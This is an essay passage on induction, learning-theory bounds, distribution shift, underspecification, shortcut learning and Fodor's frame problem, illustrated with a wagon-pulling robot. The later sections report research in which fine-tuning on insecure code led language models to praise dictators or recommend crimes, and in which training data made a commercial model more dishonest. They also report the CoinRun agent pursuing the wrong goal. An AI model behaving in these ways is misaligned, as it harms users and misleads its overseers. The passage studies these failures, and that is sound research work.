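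The designers could give their robot a strong bias by allowing only rules that depend on at most one fact. There are ten such rules. Two always give the same answer, and the other eight tell the robot to pull only when one particular fact is true, or only when it is false. Suppose ten labelled cases eliminate every rule except "pull if nothing on the wagon is about to explode". The sample then settles the six remaining cases. If the right answer also depends on the weight of the load, the robot will still give definite answers in those six cases, but some will be wrong.

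Every learning method depends on a bias, and nobody can justify a bias by logic. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this doesn't leave learning methods without justification, because a method can often be separated from its bias. *Empirical risk minimization*, probably the most standard method in machine learning, takes a sample and a hypothesis class and outputs the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. The user has to supply the class, and most of the bias comes from that choice.

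Suppose the user supplies a class of |H| rules and the sample consists of n independent draws from the training distribution. The expected error of the rule the method picks then exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln|H| / 2n). For about a million rules and the robot's 9,000 training errands, this bound is 2.8 percentage points. The reverse method, which picks the rule with the most mistakes on the sample, has an expected error within the same margin of the worst rule's. This is a good reason to prefer the first method, whichever class both are given.

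This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because the guarantee only compares the chosen rule with others in its class. If the best rule in the class is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the method will find a rule that is wrong about 40 per cent of the time. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) distinguishes a justification relative to a model, which learning theory can supply, from an absolute justification, which no model has.

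Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this with a reply to Hume by the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha. Hume thought that all inductive reasoning relies on one assumption, that nature is uniform. Sober objects that although every induction needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. The robot's designers don't need a view on the uniformity of nature if they know a few things about wagons. But that knowledge comes from earlier inductions, which needed assumptions of their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this and conclude that justifying a learned rule leads back to the ordinary problem of induction, which machine learning has made neither better nor worse.

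They also say that the method is much harder to separate from the class in deep learning, which uses large neural networks, so there is no clearly stated assumption to check.

### How many examples are enough?

When the class is finite and contains a perfect rule, we can calculate a large enough sample size once the designers choose two numbers. The first, ε, is the error rate they can tolerate. The second, δ, is the risk they will accept of drawing an unrepresentative sample. They need δ because even a random sample might, with very bad luck, contain the same case over and over.

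The calculation takes a few lines:

1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of cases from the training distribution. A bad rule is right about one random example with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. It is right about m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. The class contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
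4. This is no greater than δ as long as m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, we can be at least 1 − δ confident that every rule in the class that fits the sample has an error rate of at most ε. The same bound appears in lecture slides by Velegkas (2018). Lecture notes from the University of Delaware add that a more restricted class protects better against overfitting, where a rule matches the accidents of its sample, but commits the learner to a stronger bias.

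If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, a class of 2^20 rules, or about a million, needs 1,686 examples. The number of possible cases does not appear in the formula, so 1,686 examples are enough however many there are. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 70 examples.

A class with no bias needs far more examples, because the learner reaches its target by seeing nearly every case. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 possible cases and therefore 2^1,024 possible rules, for which the bound is 71,278 examples, or about 70 per case. Fewer would suffice, but even if all 1,024 cases are equally common, it takes about 4,700 random examples, on average, before the unseen cases make up only 1 per cent of the total.

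The bound also helps explain why good results from a small class are impressive. If the right answers were coin tosses, the probability that any of 2^20 rules would match them on 100 different cases would be at most 2^20 / 2^100, which is less than one in a trillion trillion. If one of the rules matches, anyone who thought it even slightly plausible that the answers follow such a rule should be nearly certain that they do. Wolpert's equal weights prevent this inference because they give almost no weight to target functions that follow a simple rule.

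If the robot's class has 2^20 rules and one of them is perfect, the result implies that 9,000 errands are enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that any of these rules that fits them all is wrong on fewer than 2 errands in 1,000. This holds for the rule that checks for explosives as well as the one that ignores them. But like the held-out test, the guarantee concerns only the average error over errands from that building. If 1 errand in 10,000 involves a wet floor, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still be well within the guaranteed error rate.

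The average also counts a wasted trip and an explosion as one mistake each. The designers could count an explosion as 10,000 mistakes, but this wouldn't add any explosions to their record. To be sure that the robot's error rate is below one in a million, they would need about 17 million errands under the bound.

### Events that have not happened yet

Suppose the designers find no bombs in their 10,000 recorded errands. If each errand independently has probability p of involving a bomb, the probability of seeing none in n errands is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. The previous bound gives the same result when the class contains a single rule, because ln|H| is then zero and ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3.

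So the 10,000 errands are still consistent with a rate of nearly 3 bombs in 10,000. At that rate, a robot that runs 100 errands a day would meet a bomb about once a month. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the designers would need 3 million errands without a bomb. The held-out test gives a weaker assurance than the full record, because 1,000 errands without a mistake are consistent with an error rate of 3 in 1,000.

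The rule of three applies to an event that the designers specify before they look at the record. It does not limit the combined probability of everything absent from the record, because there could be a great many such events, each very rare. Statisticians call this total the *missing mass*. I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953 and credited the estimate to Alan Turing. If n is the number of cases recorded and N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once among them, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next case will be of a new type is N₁/n.

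If we remove one errand from the record at random, the rest include none of the same type exactly when that type appears once in the full record. This is true of N₁ of the n errands. The removed errand stands in for the next one to arrive, so N₁/n estimates the chance that the next errand will be of a new type.

Suppose the designers sort their 10,000 errands by what was on the wagon, and 60 kinds of load appear exactly once, such as an aquarium, a wedding cake and a crate of live crabs. The estimated share of errands with a kind of load missing from the record is then 60/10,000, or 0.6 per cent. At 100 errands a day, the robot would get about four loads a week of a kind it has never carried. By the rule of three, any one kind that the designers thought of beforehand but did not find in the record probably makes up less than 0.03 per cent of errands. All the missing kinds together make up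 an estimated 0.6 per cent, which is twenty times that limit.

This estimate is useful because it requires no list of possible surprises. It doesn't show which new loads will be dangerous or what the robot should do about them. It also depends on which differences between errands the designers decide to count, much as with Fodor's fridgeons. If they sort errands by exact weight in grams, route and time of day, every errand is the only one of its type, so N₁ equals n and the estimated probability that the next errand will be new is one. If they sort only into light and heavy, the estimate is zero.

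The missing mass also helps address Wolpert's complaint that standard guarantees apply to all cases from the training distribution, including repeats of cases in the sample. Wolpert showed that a low training error, a simple class and a large sample do not together ensure a low error on unseen cases. In *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006) largely resolved this problem in practice by proving that a rule's error on unseen cases differs from its overall error by at most the probability that the next case repeats one in the sample. A large sample with few repeats is evidence that this probability is small, because the sample would contain many repeats if they were likely.

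Roos and colleagues calculated the resulting limits for several standard data sets, at 95 per cent confidence. A set of 4,177 records of abalone, a kind of shellfish, contains no repeats, and the two error rates can differ by at most 3.8 percentage points. A breast-cancer set with 699 records and 236 repeats gives a limit of 100 points, which rules out nothing. Where the method works, it answers Wolpert's complaint quite well, but only for unseen cases that are new combinations from the same source.

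### When the robot moves to another building

All of these guarantees assume that future cases come from the training distribution. If the designers send the robot to a different building, there may be a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations it was trained on and those it meets in use. Shai Ben-David and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), proved a bound for this situation. For any rule h in the hypothesis class:

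error of h in the new setting ≤ error of h in the old setting + ½d + λ

The designers can estimate the first term on the right from their held-out test. The second term, ½d, measures how much the two settings differ with respect to the hypothesis class. Each pair of rules in the class disagrees on some fraction of cases in the old setting and some fraction in the new one, and ½d is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair.

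In the office building, the rule "pull if the load weighs less than 50 kilograms" and the same rule with its condition about explosives disagree about one errand in a million. Suppose the new building belongs to a quarry, where 5 per cent of errands involve a light load that is about to explode. The two rules disagree about all of those, so ½d is at least 5 percentage points. The designers can discover this from enough records of what is on the wagons at the quarry, without knowing the right answers there. A large value is a sign that a rule may fail, but it isn't proof, because the same bound applies to the careful rule, which would do well at the quarry.

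The third term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors in the old and new settings that any single rule in the class achieves. If some rule works well in both, λ is small. To measure λ, the designers need to know the right answers in the new setting.

Suppose a fifth of the wagons in both buildings carry a red tag. In the office a red tag means "take this one", and in the new building it means "leave this one". The wagons look alike in the two places, so ½d is zero. The robot has learned the office convention perfectly, so its old error is also zero. But every rule is wrong about each tagged wagon in one building or the other, which makes λ at least 20 percentage points. The robot gets every tagged wagon in the new building wrong.

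A contingency that the designers never thought to record also adds to λ. If the robot's inputs include only the weight of the load, no rule in its class can mention explosives. If the quarry's loads weigh the same as the office's, ½d is again zero, and the 5 per cent of errands with explosives add to λ instead. The designers could not detect the difference however many weights they recorded at the quarry. They would have to send somebody there to find out, for a sample of the wagons, whether it had been right to pull them.

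## Trained systems that agree on the sample and differ outside it

The robot and its two rules about the wagon are imaginary. Researchers can test whether real systems also agree on their training examples and differ elsewhere by training a system several times on the same examples, then comparing the trained versions on inputs unlike those examples.

Most of these experiments use neural networks, which compute their answers from a large set of numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights, goes through the examples in a random order, and adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. A number called the random seed determines both the starting weights and the order. Two runs with the same examples and method but different seeds finish with different weights.

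*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data. The problem with the red tags was different, because no rule could be right in both buildings. With an underspecified procedure, a rule that works in both places, like the rule about explosives, may be available and may pass the held-out test as easily as any other, but nothing in the procedure favors it.

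### Fifty copies of an image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They then stress-tested the copies on ImageNet's held-out photographs with artificial damage, such as heavy pixelation, and on ObjectNet, a set of new photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The standard deviation in the table measures how far a typical copy was from the average.

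| Test | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, their scores varied more than twenty times as much, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs was of little use in predicting its score on these. Even copies with similar scores often gave different answers. For kinds of object found in both collections, two copies disagreed about 25 per cent of the ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of ObjectNet's, though many of those disagreements must have been between two wrong answers.

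The averages in the table matter more than the variation. Pixelation lowered the copies' scores by 56 points on average, and the difference between the best and worst seeds is small compared with that shared loss. Underspecification explains why the copies differ, but it doesn't explain most of the loss.

ResNet-50 is an old model, and larger ones do better on these tests. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger related model first trained on far more images. The copies averaged 55.5 per cent accuracy on pixelated photographs. But they still differed on photographs with changed contrast, where their average accuracy was 46.2 per cent and the standard deviation across copies was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs. Ten copies of a medical model for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training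 data than on the standard test.

### A hundred copies of a language model

Accuracy scores show that the copies differ, but not what rules they follow. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) got a clearer view of the rules in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, an early language model that had already learned from a large amount of text, and trained it further (*fine-tuning*) on pairs of sentences to decide whether the first implies the second. They did this 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small component that outputs the answer.

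All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-out pairs of the same kind. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs like this one:

- The doctor visited the lawyer.
- The lawyer visited the doctor.

The copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs in which the two sentences use the same words but the first doesn't imply the second. Guessing would get about half of these pairs right, so a copy that scores zero is following a rule, answering as though a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This rule works often enough on ordinary pairs that the held-out test did not reveal it.

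The training pairs came from a standard collection that nobody had designed to be ambiguous. The 100 copies performed fairly consistently on five of the test's six broad categories, and most of the variation was in sentences where shared words are misleading. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies fall into two groups, one that uses sentence structure and one that relies on shared words. The two groups' weights lie in separate regions of low error, so the groups differ in more than degree.

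Some differences in test scores between copies are due only to chance in which questions the test includes. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all its variation reflected real differences between copies. Chance in the choice of questions can't explain a range from 0 to 66 per cent, but it could account for many of the small differences reported between training runs.

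### Shortcuts

Relying on shared words is an example of *shortcut learning*, in which a system learns a rule that works on the data it is trained and tested on but not under the conditions its designers care about. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of this problem. They point to related findings in comparative psychology and education, and suggest that biological learners may take shortcuts too.

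A held-out test is good at detecting overfitting but not shortcuts. For example, it would reveal that a robot has memorised its training errands, but not that it ignores explosives. Collecting more examples from the same source won't remove a shortcut that also works on those examples.

D'Amour and colleagues cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helps on held-out photographs as much as on training photographs, but it would be missing if the system were used before a doctor had examined the patient. This case isn't purely one of underspecification, because the doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, in which case the most accurate rule for that collection has to use the ink. By contrast, the copies of BERT that relied on shared words didn't need that shortcut,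 since other copies scored just as well without it.

### The coin at the end of the level

Systems that choose actions can take shortcuts too. In reinforcement learning, a system, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, against a wall.

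The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, though it still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but it pursues the wrong goal there. They distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent does nothing sensible. They also distinguish it from a badly chosen reward, because the reward here was exactly what the designers wanted.

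"Go to the coin" and "go right" lead to the same place in every training level, so the levels don't determine which rule to follow when the two diverge. More levels of the same kind don't help. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, used 100,000 different training levels and got the same failure. The layout varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

A third candidate rule was "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested it by making the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it got that far, which supports "go right". But the agent has two components, one that chooses its moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The critic had therefore learned a different wrong rule from the component that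 chooses moves, although both were trained on the same levels.

When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. So the training levels don't have to include every position, but somebody has to realise that the coin's position matters. The designers of a real system may not know which of its many features to vary.

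It isn't always clear which rule is wrong. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training mazes fit both rules equally well, so whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers meant the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

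### Narrow training with broad effects

In CoinRun, the agent learned a rule that was too crude. Language models can also go wrong by learning a rule much broader than the examples seem to call for. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

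*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 preregistered questions. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting answers.

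At least two rules fit the 6,000 examples. One is to write insecure code when someone asks for code, and the other is to harm the user whenever there is an opportunity. Both rules produce insecure code when a user asks for code, but they produce different answers when a user wants advice on a quarrel with a neighbour, and the examples don't determine which answer is right. Betley and colleagues also ran a comparison in which the users asked for the same flawed code for a course on security. A helpful assistant could supply that code, so the harmful rule fits less well, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

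*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned on outdated names of birds and then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The names fit "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone from the nineteenth century" equally well. They don't determine whether the model should use old names for other birds, use other old words, or answer as if the date were in the nineteenth century.

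Other researchers have confirmed that emergent misalignment occurs, but it is less consistent than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models with two random seeds each. To account for the harm that any fine-tuning can do, they compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. Two of the 12 became more misaligned with both seeds, and another three with only one. The effect also depends on the model's starting point. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same insecure-code training was applied to versions of a model saved at different stages of its earlier training, and some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer.

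Data other than code can have a stronger effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of answers were misaligned in models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, with 1,344 answers from each. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found rates between about 17 and 35 per cent across several models and subjects, while well-behaved examples rarely had this effect. These results should not be ranked against one another, because such rates depend heavily on the questions, the model judging the answers, and the judge's cutoff for misalignment, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

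Two other results are reasons for caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect and at first found that a few good examples removed it almost at once, but much of that recovery turned out to depend on the length of the responses in the training data. Nadaf repeated the comparison with security courses on a smaller model and got the opposite result. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. The idea that a model infers bad intentions from its examples may therefore hold only for some models.

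Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. Nadaf proposes that the model already represents what kind of person is speaking, and that training on bad advice in one subject shifts this representation for all subjects. To find the representation, Nadaf had a model process the same words under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking that pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been trained on bad advice raised them to as much as 45.4 per cent. These results are good evidence that the pattern can cause misaligned answers, but weaker evidence about why the effect spreads, because blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

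Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. Using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning examples. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts, so single answers are probably harder to predict. When they told a model to act as an evil character, distance made no difference, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning also works by giving the model an evil persona. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning bad medical advice into code, cut the misalignment by about half, even though the content stayed the same.

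Both explanations depend on how the model was organised before it saw the narrow examples. Quine thought that people generalise using an inborn sense of similarity. A language model also generalises by some measure of similarity, but it need not match ours, since few people would expect bad medical advice to corrupt a model half as much when written as code.

This makes the effects hard for people to predict. Ye and colleagues built a search procedure that produced 6,575 ordinary-looking training sets with hard-to-guess side effects. They showed some of these sets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to identify a behaviour that each one caused. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86 per cent, so the data did contain usable clues. Ye and colleagues also report that a set of business examples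 used to train Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's commercial models, accidentally made it more dishonest, and that the company discovered this only after release.

### The preference for simple rules

Neural networks usually do well on new cases from the same source as the sample, which could suggest that these disagreements are exceptions. ResNet-50 correctly classifies three quarters of its held-out photographs among 1,000 categories. A rule chosen at random from all those that fit the sample would do no better than guessing on new cases, so something must make the bad rules unlikely.

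Valle-Pérez and colleagues proposed an answer in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same rule, and far more settings compute a simple rule than a complicated one. A rule is simple here if a short computer program could compute it. Part of the evidence comes from untrained networks, as *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) explains. Researchers give a network random weights, see which rule it computes on yes-or-no inputs, and repeat. Simple rules come up much more often than they would if every rule were equally likely.

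The example of the robot with four yes-or-no facts, where 64 rules still fit after ten cases, shows how much this could help. Suppose that random weights produce the simplest of those 64 rules a thousand times as often as each of the other 63. If training picks rules in the same proportions, it will return the simplest with probability 1,000/1,063, or about 94 per cent. If the simplest rule is also the true one, the robot will usually get all six unseen cases right.

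A preference for simple rules does not conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, because it helps only where the true rules tend to be simple. Many real tasks seem to have simple rules, which would explain why the same kind of network succeeds on so many of them. Valle-Pérez and colleagues do not expect a network to predict the output of a good random-number generator, and they call the question of when their assumptions hold a deep problem. Random weights are also only indirect evidence about trained ones. Still, the preference is a good answer to the worry that a network will learn one of the countless absurd rules that fit its data.

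A preference for simple rules protects a network from absurd ones, but it helps much less when the intended rule is not the only simple rule that fits the sample. "Go right" is probably easier for a network to learn than "find the coin", because the network doesn't have to recognise a coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal partly because the substitutes use simpler features. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) states that networks trained on pictures also tend to learn easy features, such as background or texture, instead of the object itself. In these cases, the preference for simple rules steers the network towards the shortcut.

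The broad effects of narrow fine-tuning may have a similar cause. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, looking for a solution that fit the examples equally well without the broad effects, and found no strong candidate. By stopping training early, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the misalignment in five of the seven runs where it appeared and keep at least 90 per cent of the skill the model was learning. These results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues used a stricter standard, requiring an equally good fit to the training data. Together, they suggest that a broad rule can be easier to reach than a narrow one when training continues until the fit is as close as possible.

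A strong preference also makes a wrong rule harder to notice. The 100 copies of BERT gave different answers about the doctor and the lawyer, so comparing them could have shown that the training data did not settle the answer. The CoinRun agents behaved the same way whatever the random seed, so someone who trained several and moved the coin would have seen them all run to the right.

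## How a system could know what is relevant

The BERT copies that failed on the doctor and lawyer example had learned to ignore word order, and the CoinRun agent had learned to ignore the coin. Their training examples did not determine which features of the input mattered, and both systems relied on the wrong ones. Fodor and Dreyfus had asked long before how any thinker could determine *relevance*, the bearing of a fact on the decision or inference at hand.

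The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two problems. The epistemological problem is how a system could tell which facts are relevant to its task. The computational problem is how it could confine itself to those facts without first checking all the others.

Dennett's third robot, R2D1, which was still sorting out irrelevant implications when the bomb went off, had a computational problem. Suppose the designers build a fourth robot that picks ten of its 10,000 facts at random and considers only those before acting. It always acts in time, so it has no computational problem, but the ten facts will include the one about the bomb only once in a thousand attempts, on average.

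### Fodor's argument

Fodor was a leading defender of the computational theory of mind, which holds that mental processes are computations over sentence-like representations. Yet he came to doubt that the theory could explain how people form beliefs and make decisions. His argument, which he developed in several books from 1983 onwards, goes roughly like this:

1. Belief formation is *isotropic*, meaning that any fact a person knows could turn out to bear on any question.
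2. Whether a fact bears on a question depends on what else the person believes.
3. A computation responds only to local properties of the representations it works on, such as which symbols they contain and in what order.
4. So a computation could judge relevance only by going through the person's beliefs as a whole.
5. People have far too many beliefs for that, yet they judge relevance quickly and fairly well.
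6. So people do not judge relevance by computation.

If your sister works at a chocolate factory that will close if cocoa gets any more expensive, the price of cocoa is relevant to whether she will move house this year. But the sentence "cocoa is getting more expensive" is the same whether or not you have such a sister, so a computation that examined only that sentence could not discover its relevance to her plans. Fodor thought reasoning by analogy was the purest case of isotropy, because it depends on connecting subjects that nobody had thought were related.

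Fodor did not think all mental processes were like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you have measured them. The visual system does not use what you know about the lines. Fodor called such processes informationally encapsulated. They draw on a small, fixed stock of information, so he saw no obstacle to explaining them as computations.

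Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, challenge the claim that people have too many beliefs to search. Fodor wrote that a person's beliefs are "vastly too large a space to have to search" just to decide whether to carry an umbrella. But a search need not examine every item. A computer that keeps a billion items in a suitably ordered tree can find any one of them in about 30 comparisons, because each comparison rules out half of the remaining items. Shanahan and Baars conclude that nobody has shown that searching a person's beliefs is computationally infeasible.

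An index like this works only if the system can identify what to look up. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a web search for "banana" and "mandolin", which finds every page that mentions both in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has realised that those two words are relevant. An index would have helped Dennett's first robot, since looking up "wagon" would have returned the fact that the bomb was on it. The robot would have had more trouble if the bomb had been in a toolbox, the toolbox in a crate, and the crate on the wagon, because finding the bomb would have taken a chain of lookups. If each lookup returns a hundred facts, following every lead four lookups deep means examining a hundred million facts.

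The robot could stop sooner, but it wouldn't know whether the next lookup would have revealed a bomb. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", because Hamlet keeps finding reasons to reconsider killing his uncle. He described the frame problem as Hamlet's problem from an engineer's point of view.

### Dreyfus's regress

An obvious way to limit the search is to let the context determine what is relevant. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard. The robot can now fill the cup, which is relevant if it is making tea, and it can reach the shelf underneath, which is relevant if it is cleaning the cupboard. Designers could give the robot a list of relevant facts for each context.

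The robot would then have to recognise which context it was in. A boiling kettle is a good sign that somebody is making tea, unless the robot is in a shop that demonstrates kettles. The robot must therefore recognise the shop first, and it can do that only by picking out the features that distinguish shops from kitchens. Those features could mislead it too, for instance on a film set. Dreyfus argued that designers who take this approach face "a regress of contexts", because the robot needs a wider context to select the features by which it recognises each narrower one.

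The regress stops if some features trigger a response without the system first judging them relevant. People who hear a fire alarm get up and leave without working out what kind of situation makes alarms important. The same answer applies to Fodor's related objection that a thinker who relies on rules of thumb must first decide which rule to use, then how to decide that, and so on. If a few simple cues trigger a built-in rule, the system does not first have to decide to use it.

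Cues will sometimes mislead, as when somebody is only testing the alarm. Dreyfus's larger worry was that fixed cues work only in narrow domains such as chess, where the designers know in advance everything that could matter, whereas people cope with contexts that nobody has listed. He concluded that AI should give up internal representations and start from the body's skill in coping with familiar surroundings. Salay replies in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI* that this conclusion was too hasty. The regress does seem too narrow to support it, because it arises for a system that needs a rule to select every feature it uses, and a system could have representations without needing such rules.

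### Settling for less

The usual answer to the computational problem in programs that reason with symbols is McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy, which updates only the records of what has changed. But a robot that updates only the teacup's location could lose track of a spoon in the cup. Fodor objected that the strategy assumes a way of dividing the world into situations, and that whoever makes that division has already decided what is relevant to what.

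McDermott replied that people lose track of spoons too. Beginners at chess overlook consequences of their moves even though everything they need to know is on the board. Under Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, such incomplete searches are reasonable, because a thinker with limited time does better to stop at a good enough answer than to keep looking for the best one.

Shanahan and Baars call human fallibility a "red herring", and they are right that it doesn't remove the problem. People miss many relevant facts, but they also find many, and that success needs explaining. A robot that considers ten facts at random has bounded rationality of a sort, but it is still useless. Fodor's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, is that limiting what a system considers doesn't explain how to set the limit so that it includes the right information. The encyclopedia cites a 2013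 paper by S. J. Chow on the same point. Rules of thumb can solve the computational problem by keeping a search short, without making it likely that the search finds the relevant facts.

Relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson introduced in 1986 mainly to explain how people understand one another, offers more guidance on when to stop. According to the theory, information is more relevant to someone when it lets them draw more worthwhile conclusions and takes less effort to process. People try the interpretations and assumptions that come to mind most easily and stop when these have led to enough worthwhile conclusions. If you are about to leave for the station and hear that your train is cancelled, you learn a lot for little effort. Working out whether the train's number is prime would take more effort and wouldn't affect your plans.

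Relevance theory sensibly describes what a good selection of facts would look like. But a robot can't rank its facts by how much each would change its conclusions unless it has already drawn those conclusions, which is the work the ranking was meant to save. It has to estimate each fact's effect in advance from something quick to check, such as how often similar facts have mattered before. Relevance theory doesn't supply these estimates, so they have to come from experience.

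Other critics think Fodor asks too much. Steven Pinker objects in *So how does the mind work* that Fodor models everyday thinking on what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. Falling apples are relevant to the motions of the planets, but almost nobody who saw an apple fall noticed the connection. Dietrich and Fields also trace Fodor's position to a notion of ideal rationality, and *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* rejects his norm of rationality because nobody could satisfy it.

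I think these critics are right about the standard. If knowing what is relevant meant being sure of missing nothing, people wouldn't know it either, and there would be no such ability to explain. People usually pick out the facts that matter in the kinds of situation they often meet. A system could in principle learn to do the same from examples, but the sample would have to include enough situations in which those facts made a difference.

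### Specialists that compete

Shanahan and Baars complain that the design of Dennett's robot is "absurd", because a single process works through a long list one item at a time. They propose that the brain avoids this by means of a *global workspace*, an idea Baars had put forward in 1988 as a theory of consciousness. It works in a cycle:

1. Many specialised processes work on the current situation at the same time, each looking for one kind of thing.
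2. Those that find something compete for access to a shared workspace.
3. The workspace broadcasts the winner's information to all the specialists.
4. The broadcast changes what the specialists find next, and the competition begins again.

Suppose someone looks at an inkblot and sees an elephant. Shanahan and Baars attribute to Fodor the view that a central process would check whether the blot is a face, then whether it is a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. They propose instead that a specialist process for elephant shapes is always running and responds as soon as a suitable blot appears, without a search through other shapes first. This is a good answer to the computational problem if the brain can run enough specialists at once.

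The epistemological problem reappears in the competition between processes. Shanahan and Baars suggest in a footnote that each process could assign a number to its own relevance, with the highest number winning. If the process for bombs assigns itself a 3 and the process for wall colours assigns itself a 5, the robot considers the wall colours. Dividing up the work makes each judgement easier, since a process that detects elephants needs information only about elephants. But the numbers have to be comparable across processes, and the architecture doesn't determine what they should be.

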